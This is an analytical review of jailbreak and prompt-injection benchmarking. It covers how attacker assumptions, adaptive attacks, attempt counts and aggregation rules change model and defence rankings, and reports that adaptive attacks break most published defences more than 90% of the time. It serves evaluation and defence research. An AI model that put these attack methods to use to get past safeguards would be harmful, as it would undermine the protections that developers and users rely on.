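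When Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, the predictors did not correlate reliably with the ordinary attacks but did correlate well with a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Nine related models are too few to settle which result holds. The researchers also note that their 65 models are not independent data points, and they decline to use the p-values for formal hypothesis tests. These findings don't test plain requests directly, but they are a reason to expect a lower correlation with an unfamiliar attacker than with the attacks used to develop the method.

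### Does it work on newer models?

No one seems to have repeated the study on a similar number of newer models. Smaller experiments since then suggest that plain requests are still enough to identify a weak model, but that the stronger ones are hard to rank this way.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and the newer Qwen3-8B with eight attacks and a set of plain requests. One of their three measures of success was based on whether the answer was specific and convincing. By that measure, plain requests succeeded on 24% of goals for Vicuna and on none for the other two models. Vicuna was also the most vulnerable model under seven of the eight attacks. Qwen3 was more vulnerable than Llama 2 under seven of the eight, a difference that plain requests did not show. The gap was especially large with AutoDAN, which succeeded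 on 46% of goals for Qwen3 and 0% for Llama 2. The test had only 50 goals, which is the threshold that Beyer and colleagues gave, so a larger test might have shown a difference between Qwen3 and Llama 2 on plain requests too.

Ties also appear among the leading commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared random search, the lower-effort substitute, with expert design. It used 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations that experts had assembled from the same pool. It counted "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than 75% of the goals in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Both methods found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across ten combinations of model and area, the two methods' success rates correlated with a rho of 0.93. Neither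 method found any universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so those two models tied at zero.

Repeating plain requests might make them useful again for models that score near zero. Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 100 times, with the usual randomness in its responses switched on. The share of goals with at least one successful response, meaning a specific and convincing answer, rose from 0% to 50%. Repetition could therefore reveal differences that a single response misses, with much less computation than running 727 attack prompts. They tried this on only one model, so we don't yet know whether repeated plain requests would rank models as an ensemble does.

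## What does an ensemble assume about the attacker, and what happens when an assumption fails?

Anyone who chooses an ensemble also decides what the simulated attacker can see, what it knows and what resources it has. The test makes a model look safer than it is if real attackers have more access, knowledge or resources than assumed, and less safe if they have less. Either error distorts a ranking only when it affects some models more than others.

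### Access to the model

Most jailbreak tests assume that the attacker has to work through the model's input. Even GCG uses the weights only to search for a better prompt. That assumption is reasonable for a closed model that runs on its developer's servers, but anybody can download an open-weight model and change it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and that users can disable any monitoring around it. The developer cannot repair copies that other people already hold. A ranking of open and closed models based only on prompt attacks therefore makes the open ones look safer than they are.

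Tests can also make attacks easier than they would be in practice. Companies often run separate filters alongside a model to catch attacks. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested Google's Gemini models with those filters switched off. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, left them out of one test of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that this raises the success rate above what real attackers would achieve.

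### Knowledge of the defence

In security engineering, a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Tests of AI defences, however, often assume that the attacker doesn't know how the defence works.

Nasr and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from knowing about MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. An automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON, and in 95% with full information. Tests that leave out this information make defences look better in general, and probably exaggerate safety most when a defence depends on a secret.

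### Feedback

A fixed file of prompts simulates an attacker who never sees a response. Wallace and colleagues compared attackers with and without feedback in the setting of a public prompt-injection contest from late 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when asked for a single attack on an older model. It did better when it could first try its attacks on the target.

Some of that improvement could come from having more tries, so Wallace and colleagues ran a separate experiment that gave two attackers the same number of queries. The attacker that read each result before writing its next attack succeeded more often than the one that made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

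Kurakin and colleagues varied whether the attacker could read the target's reasoning. They built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent reads planted text while carrying out a user's task, and counted the scenarios in which no attack succeeded. With the reasoning hidden, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 70. When the same attacker could read the reasoning, the counts fell to 92, 61 and 68. The two Flash models swapped ranks, but the gaps between them, three and seven scenarios, could easily be chance.

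### Budget

The attacker in those experiments was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could together make 320 attempts per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest version of this attacker in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 66% after all 320. A tester who stopped at 150 would have missed more than half of the successful attacks on that model.

A large budget can also undermine a ranking by producing ties among the weakest models, just as a small budget produces ties among the strongest. After 150 attempts, the four weakest models resisted in 1% to 5% of scenarios. After 320 attempts, all four resisted in 1%.

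AISI avoids this problem by measuring how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. For two systems released six months apart, the times were 10 minutes and more than 7 hours. Experts eventually broke both, so a success rate with no time limit would not have separated them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, calls expert time a rough measure. The time depends on the expert, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

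### Skill

When a model writes the attack prompts, the strength of the attack depends on that model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse, then ran up to four attack methods on 50 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best method. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

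An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Against any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If *a* and *t* are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, as fractions, the fitted curve is

$$\log\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}}=k\left(\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)+b$$

The median curve across targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For a target that scores 0.80, the formula predicts that an attacker scoring 0.62, about as high as the strongest one in the study, would succeed on 9% of goals. An attacker that also scores 0.80 would succeed on 31%, and one that scores 0.898, the figure the researchers assume for a human red-teamer, would succeed on 64%.

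Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B didn't follow the same curve as the other targets. They were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, possibly because Meta trained them more heavily for safety. If every target followed the curve, a better attacker would raise all the success rates without changing the order of the models. But many models in the six-attack study derive from Llama 3 8B, so the curve doesn't reliably predict how a stronger attacker would have changed that study's ranking.

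AISI found a much weaker link between a target's capability and its robustness than Panfilov and colleagues did. Using attacks from a public competition, it compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness, compared with 83% in the study by Panfilov and colleagues after they excluded the four Llama models.

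These results may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a wide range makes a strong relationship easier to find. Their most capable targets were also more capable than any of the attackers, whereas AISI used attacks written by people. Davies attributes the large recent improvements mainly to what companies spent on safeguards, and only slightly to smarter models.

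More recently, Kurakin and colleagues varied the attacker by keeping the search program the same and changing the model that ran it. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each target resisted 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
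| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% |

In these runs, where the attacker could not see the target's reasoning, neither Flash model found any weakness in Gemini 4 Argon. Two open-weight attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, did, but in only about 3% of scenarios. The targets' ranking changed much less than their scores did (Spearman's rho between the first and last columns, calculated from these figures, is 0.92). But the attackers in the table all came from the same family and used the same search program, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a different type of attacker would rank the targets the same way.

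General capability is only a rough guide to attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues found that the social-science parts of the exam predicted success better than the science and engineering parts, and suggest that persuasion may matter. Kurakin and colleagues instead found that the better attackers tended to be better at exploiting software flaws, though they compared only five models. Training can also raise attacking skill directly. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5 to attack other models, and the resulting model, GPT-Red, succeeded in far more of the contest scenarios than the original GPT-5.5 did. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their formula might not account for such specialised training.

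Attackers no longer need much skill. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models initial instructions and let them attack nine other models in conversation without further help. They report an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests, which is exactly 68 out of 70, so a request probably counted as a success if any attacker succeeded against any target. If so, the rate is a poor measure of how a typical target performed, but it does show how much of an attack an unskilled person could delegate to a model.

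### Goals

Davies reports that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated their defences on a few dangerous subjects. An ensemble that tests only for biological misuse will make such a model look very safe, while one that tests mostly for other harms will make it look weak. Which of two models ranks as safer can therefore depend on the mix of harms tested.

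Prompt-injection tests usually give the attacker openly malicious goals, such as stealing private data. A model may resist these attacks because it detects the harm, even if it would follow other planted instructions. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose harmless goals with no connection to the user's task. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker plants an instruction for the agent to record a blood-pressure reading. They argue that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

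The choice of goals may have a large effect. With the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the method succeeded in about 89% of these scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. A version of the method succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark with malicious goals. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goals, because in the AgentDojo test the attacker had 25 attempts instead of 150 and faced Google's additional filters.

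### Number of turns

Single-turn tests, such as the six-attack ensemble, probably underestimate what an attacker can do over a longer conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with conversations of up to six turns. In the five categories of harm where single prompts worked least well, success rose by up to 44.8% with six turns. Single-turn tests may therefore underestimate attackers most in the categories where a model appears safest.

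It is less clear that the turns themselves cause the difference. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single messages and found that these often worked at least as well as the original conversations. But an attacker had already developed those conversations. Each additional turn gives the attacker another attempt and another response to learn from, so conversation may be more useful for finding a jailbreak than for delivering it.

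### A model met in a fresh state

Benchmarks usually test a model in its default state, with nothing in its context before the attack. In use, a model often has a system prompt, instructions from the company or user that come before the conversation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether ordinary system prompts change a model's resistance. They prepared jailbreaks against seven models in the default state, then sent them to the same models with system prompts that assigned one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted.

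One attack's success rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58% with the conscientious personality. Another's fell from 54% in the default state to 2% under the most favourable personality, against Llama 3.1 8B. None of the models complied with plain harmful requests in any state, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed these differences. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share. These changed a success rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

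In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the model more vulnerable than the default state did. We would expect about as many if the default were typical of the six states, because some other state would then be worse in five out of six combinations, or 17.5 out of 21. The size of the changes is better evidence than this count, especially since the attackers had tuned their prompts to the default state.

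These changes could reorder a ranking because the same personality affected models and attacks differently. On Llama 2 7B, the conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack by 56 points and that of a second by 4, but did not raise that of a third. But all seven models are small, open and at least two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current commercial models.

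### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The static attacks in many defence papers combine several of these assumptions, namely that the attacker doesn't know the defence, gets no feedback and doesn't try to improve the attack. Nasr and colleagues dropped these assumptions and attacked 12 published defences, each with one or more of four adaptive methods: gradient search, reinforcement learning (training an attacker model by trial and error), a search in which a language model repeatedly revises earlier attempts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

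Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
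| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every trial |

AgentDojo's static attacks reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Li and colleagues' human testers had defeated circuit breakers on about half of their goals, and Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with reinforcement learning. The two teams' sets of goals weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

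Even the automated adaptive search missed attacks that people found. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively in 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

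### Ties near zero

Some defences that looked equally good under static attacks differed widely under adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini alone and with seven defences. AgentDojo's static attack scored 0% against all eight set-ups, while the adaptive search scored between 47% and 81%. Repeating the static test could not have ranked the set-ups.

They tested the same defences on three other models, where the static attack did sometimes succeed. The rank correlations between static and adaptive results, calculated from their figures, varied widely.

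| Model | Range of static success rates | Spearman's rho with the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% to 30% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% to 35% | 0.39 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 0% to 6% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | Undefined |

With only eight set-ups per model, these correlations are rough. A low correlation is expected for MetaSecAlign, since most of its static scores differ by only a few scenarios. The result for Llama 3.3 is more worrying, because its static scores were well spread out and still gave a poor ordering.

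### Tailored attacks are hard to compare

An attack designed for one defence tests that defence better but makes it harder to compare with others. If one team of attackers breaks defence A in 95% of cases and another breaks defence B in 70%, B may be stronger, or its attackers may have been less skilled or less persistent. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever method they thought most likely to work against each defence and used several different benchmarks. They warn that their numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses".

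Their human contest shows that such a comparison can mislead. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter was added. A filter that only blocks text can't make the model behind it more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how they used their attempts.

Practical obstacles also limit testing with adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack may need control over a particular kind of content, such as the description of a software tool, which many tasks in a benchmark don't offer. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents, therefore compares original and adaptive attacks only on tasks where both are possible. This makes the comparison fairer, but in one benchmark it left only 44 of 180 tasks. Other researchers often can't repeat a strong attack because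 its developers keep the code private for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive prompt-injection attacker that was open and reproducible, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A partial solution is to standardise the attacker's procedure and budget but let the attacks vary. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues did this for agents that browse the web in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). They placed deceptive pop-ups on copies of ten websites and first tested every defence on the same fixed pages. A language model then revised each page to defeat a particular defence, with at most ten tries per page. It used a description of how the defence works and the defence's responses to earlier versions of the page.

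The researchers tested agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the buttons and text fields on the page. Only three defences had much effect against the fixed pages for either type of agent.

| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
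| ICD | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Under the fixed attacks, SnapGuard ranked first for both the screenshot agent and the browser agent. Under the adaptive attacks, it came second to ICD for the screenshot agent and second to DeAction for the browser agent. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages had come from a check of the page's visual complexity, which is a weak indicator of whether a request is malicious. The fixed and adaptive rankings of all ten defences for the screenshot agent were still very similar (rho = 0.94).

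Testing defences with a common procedure doesn't remove the other assumptions. The model that revised the pages has only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have produced a different ranking. The choice of goals also affected the results. ICD gives the agent examples of refusing to enter passwords, and attacks on it succeeded only 46.7% of the time on login pages, so a benchmark with more of those pages would have increased its lead. DeAction ranked first for the browser agent but raised an alarm in 43 of 60 harmless runs, so a buyer might reasonably prefer a lower-ranked defence.

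### How a published ensemble ages

Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train their models to refuse them or build filters that recognise them, and the attacks then succeed less often. Part of that drop may be a real improvement that carries over to new attacks, and part may come from defences that work only on the published ones. Testing only on the published attacks can't show how much of the drop comes from each.

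Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case by training a detector called WARD on their own fixed attack pages. The attack success rate against the browser agent fell from 87% to 0%, but the false alarm rate on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. The detector had largely learned to flag pop-ups, harmful or not, yet it would have ranked first on attack success rate alone.

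OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a less extreme example. Wallace and colleagues trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, and it then resisted every human-written attack they replayed from the 2025 contest. On GPT-Red attacks and task types held out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set. The researchers had chosen some of the strongest attacks for this second test, so the age of the contest attacks doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the contest attacks could no longer reveal any weakness in the model or show whether the next one was better.

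An adaptive attacker can also become a weaker test once models have trained on its attacks. When GPT-Red ran new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the contest's setting, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. That is a strong result against a capable attacker, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

Ageing affects rankings because developers don't all train on the same attacks. A company that trains on a published set can raise its model's ranking above that of a competitor with equally good general defences. Newer models also have an advantage over those released before the set appeared. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that even learning a benchmark's format could raise a model's score without exposure to its questions. It also reports that researchers used some network intrusion detection data sets for over a decade,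 although these had become obsolete within two years.

Kurakin and colleagues report that the standard static prompt injections had largely stopped working against frontier models by mid-2025. In autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public human red-teaming contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker, with its full budget, succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios.

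Testers can respond by replacing the attacks regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes a benchmark that its maintainers can rebuild automatically as new models and attack methods appear. The benchmark uses prompts selected because they work on a group of development models. Of 13 other models, 10 were more vulnerable to these prompts than the development models were on average, so the prompts were not merely fitted to the models used to choose them. However, scores from two editions can be compared only if someone also runs the new edition on the old models.

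### Static tests as a minimum

Static tests are still useful. Nasr and colleagues describe passing them as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and say that filters still block some unsophisticated attacks. A model that fails against well-known attacks is certainly weak. Static tests are also easy to repeat on every new version of a model, and they use the same attacks on every model. Public comparisons such as FAR.AI's leaderboard still draw on fixed pools of known techniques.

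The minimum can separate models when some of them fall below it. For the four models without added defences, AgentDojo's static attack scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini, 5% against MetaSecAlign, 30% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% against Llama 3.3. The adaptive search scored 75%, 96%, 100% and 100% respectively. The static attack badly understated the danger but ranked the models consistently with the adaptive search. A test with known attacks could also have told apart the two AI systems that AISI's expert broke, because one fell to a publicly known attack in 10 minutes, whereas the other took over 7 hours and required a new attack.

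The protection this minimum gives depends on who is attacking. It is useful against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but less useful if those people can ask a reasoning model to run an adaptive attack for them, as the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues suggests they can.

Judging defences only by adaptive attacks also has a drawback. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and attacks without making the system less useful. By that standard, a defence that only slows attackers down can look worthless. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with additional training against prompt injection, and the adaptive search broke both models almost every time. But the median number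 of queries before the first success was 14 for the original and 37 for MetaSecAlign. The extra queries matter little to an attacker who can practise on a private copy, but much more to one who has to send each attempt to the victim's own assistant.

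## How do the number of attempts and the rule for combining attacks change the ranking?

Two models can swap ranks when testers change how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal or how they combine the results of different attacks, even if the goals, the attacks and the judge stay the same.

### What a success rate estimates

A success rate estimates a probability that depends on the success criteria, the distribution of goals and the attack conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues add a fourth element, the rule for deciding from the results of individual attempts whether each goal counts as achieved. Changing the rule changes the probability being estimated, but papers call every version the attack success rate.

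A comparison of two success rates is conceptually coherent if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. If one drug trial reports survival after two years and another after three, the comparison is useless however many patients took part. A comparison also needs measurement validity, which unrepresentative goals or errors by the judge can undermine. Confidence intervals don't help with either problem, because they cover only variation due to chance.

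Comparisons between kinds of harm often do not make sense. Test designers rarely match the difficulty of the requests for each kind, so if a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been easier to get past it. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real users, because it would then show how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

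### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Generation Exploitation, an attack that Huang and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG, a gradient search attack.

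For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG got a single response to its final prompt. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts it produces during its search.

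Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per goal under every setting. With one response per goal, the success rate was about 20% under all but the most random settings, but with 49 it rose steadily as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals, but on others it raised the chance from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single response, but a small chance of success adds up over 49 responses.

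Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating a plain request. Chu and colleagues had allowed 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal, but their baseline was a single plain request. When each plain request was sent 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0 (a very random setting), the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. Designers of a new attack should therefore show that it beats repeated plain requests before they attribute its success to its technique.

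The 83% is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is. The goals came from the benchmark whose political prompts the team had criticised, and one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Very random settings can also produce incoherent text that a judge wrongly counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests 100 times to the same model, with more clearly harmful goals and ordinary randomness. Their strictest judge gave a success rate of 50%, and one researcher's informal reading of the responses gave about 42%.

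### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.01, the probability of at least one success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 50% for 69 attempts and 60% for 90, even though the model is no weaker.

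Real goals differ in difficulty. If goal *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, the success rate over *n* goals under the union rule is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For one attempt, the attack success rate is the average of each goal's probability of success. As the number of attempts grows without limit, the rate approaches the share of goals that have any chance of success. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

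Attempts are not always independent. Repeating a prompt doesn't help an attacker if the model always picks the most likely next token. Slightly different versions of a prompt tend to fail together, while an adaptive attacker may improve with each attempt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that these kinds of attempts produce different curves of success rate against number of attempts. How the success rate grows therefore depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

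### A ranking that reverses with more attempts

Suppose model A complies with probability 0.02 on every goal. Model B complies with probability 0.5 on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. Their success rates after *k* independent attempts are

$$\mathrm{ASR}_A=1-0.98^k,\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_B=0.2\,(1-0.5^k)$$

| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | B |
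| 5 | 9.6% | 19.4% | B |
| 11 | 19.93% | 19.99% | B, barely |
| 12 | 21.5% | 20.0% | A |
| 50 | 63.6% | 20.0% | A |
| 200 | 98.2% | 20.0% | A |

Model B looks worse than model A up to 11 attempts, after which the ranking reverses. This happens because the models' weaknesses are spread differently across goals. If each model had the same chance of being successfully attacked on all its goals, the model with the higher chance would look worse at every number of attempts.

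The right ranking depends on the purpose. B is more vulnerable if the company running the model blocks an account after a few harmful requests, while A is more vulnerable to someone who can automate hundreds of attempts. The rates also don't show which goals make up the fifth on which B is weak, and a buyer might well prefer A if those goals are the most dangerous.

A developer who chose the number of attempts after seeing the results could make either model look better. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends fixing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results for all of them, much as some developers publish rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

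### Do real models change places?

In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that the safety ranking of two models reversed when they sampled more responses per goal. They ran GCG against Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench goals. With one response per goal, the attack succeeded on 20% of goals for Gemma and 37% for Llama. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

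The final gap of eight goals could be due to chance. When the researchers gave the gradient search a different objective, Llama remained the more vulnerable model, but the gap shrank from 23 points with one response to 5 points with 50. Sampling more responses clearly removed most of the difference between the models, but the evidence that it reversed their order is weaker.

There is better evidence that the ranking of attack methods can change. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues first gave a fictional-scenario template one response per goal and a rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32%. When each attack was limited to five responses, the template led 66% to 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The researchers found no reversal in the overall order of their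 three models.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 goals. One used ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write additions to requests, and the other randomly changed letters in the request. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the goals and ADV-LLM on 75%.

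### Predicting the rate at 1,000 attempts

Few testers can run 1,000 attempts per goal for every model, so they might estimate each goal's success probability from 100 attempts and put it into the formula. This tends to give too low a rate, because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated probability of zero, and the formula then predicts no successes in 1,000. In Feng and colleagues' tests, these predictions were wrong by an average of 12 percentage points.

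Their alternative assumes that the goals' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. For large *k*, this gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k \approx 1-C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where the constant *C* depends on both parameters. The share of goals still unbroken shrinks faster when α is larger. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the previously unbroken goals unbroken. With a version of this method, the average error fell to 1.7 points.

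The method would fail on model B. A beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, while B's real rate never passes 20%. Testers who extrapolate far beyond their data would make B look worse than it is, and might not distinguish a model that rarely complies from one that never does.

### Combining different attacks

The same problem arises when an ensemble contains several attacks. Suppose testers run three attacks on ten goals against models X and Y.

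| | Goals reached on X | Goals reached on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Attack 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Attack 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6 |
| Mean success rate | 30% | 20% |
| Union | 30% | 60% |

Y looks safer by the mean because each attack reaches fewer goals on it. X looks safer by the union because all three attacks reach the same three goals on it, whereas on Y they reach different ones. The union always lies between the best attack's success rate, which it equals on X, and the sum of all the attacks' rates, which it equals on Y.

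Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much the choice of rule changes the results. They ran nine versions of PAIR, combining three instruction templates for its attacker model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. They also ran 36 versions of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a code within the conversation and then sends the request in that code. Each test used the same 100 goals.

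| Attack and target | Mean of all versions | Best single version | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |

The choice of rule greatly affects the scores, but within each attack, the mean, the best version and the union rank the models identically. This is weak evidence that the rule seldom changes the ranking, because there are only two or three models per attack, with large differences between some of them.

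In the PAIR results for Mistral, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of goals with three rounds of rewriting, and at least one template succeeded on 88%. This combined rate would have been 69% if the weaker templates had worked only where the best one did, and about 93% if the successes had been unrelated. The successes were therefore much closer to unrelated than to fully overlapping.

Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other. But using three templates also gives the attacker three tries, and PAIR's attacker model can write different prompts each time it runs. Running the best template three times might have produced some of the same gain, so a fair test would include that as a control.

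### Which attacker does each rule describe?

| Rule | What the testers report | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average success rate of the attacks | Someone who picks one attack from the set at random |
| Worst single attack | The highest success rate of any one attack | Someone who knows which attack works best on this model and uses it for every goal |
| Union | The share of goals that at least one attack reaches | Someone who can try every attack and recognise a success |
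| Cheapest success | The lowest cost of reaching a goal, in attempts, time or money | Someone who chooses attacks by cost and gives up when a goal becomes too expensive |

The mean is the hardest rule to defend as a model of a serious attacker, who would stop using an attack that fails. It can still describe people who copy whatever jailbreak they find online.

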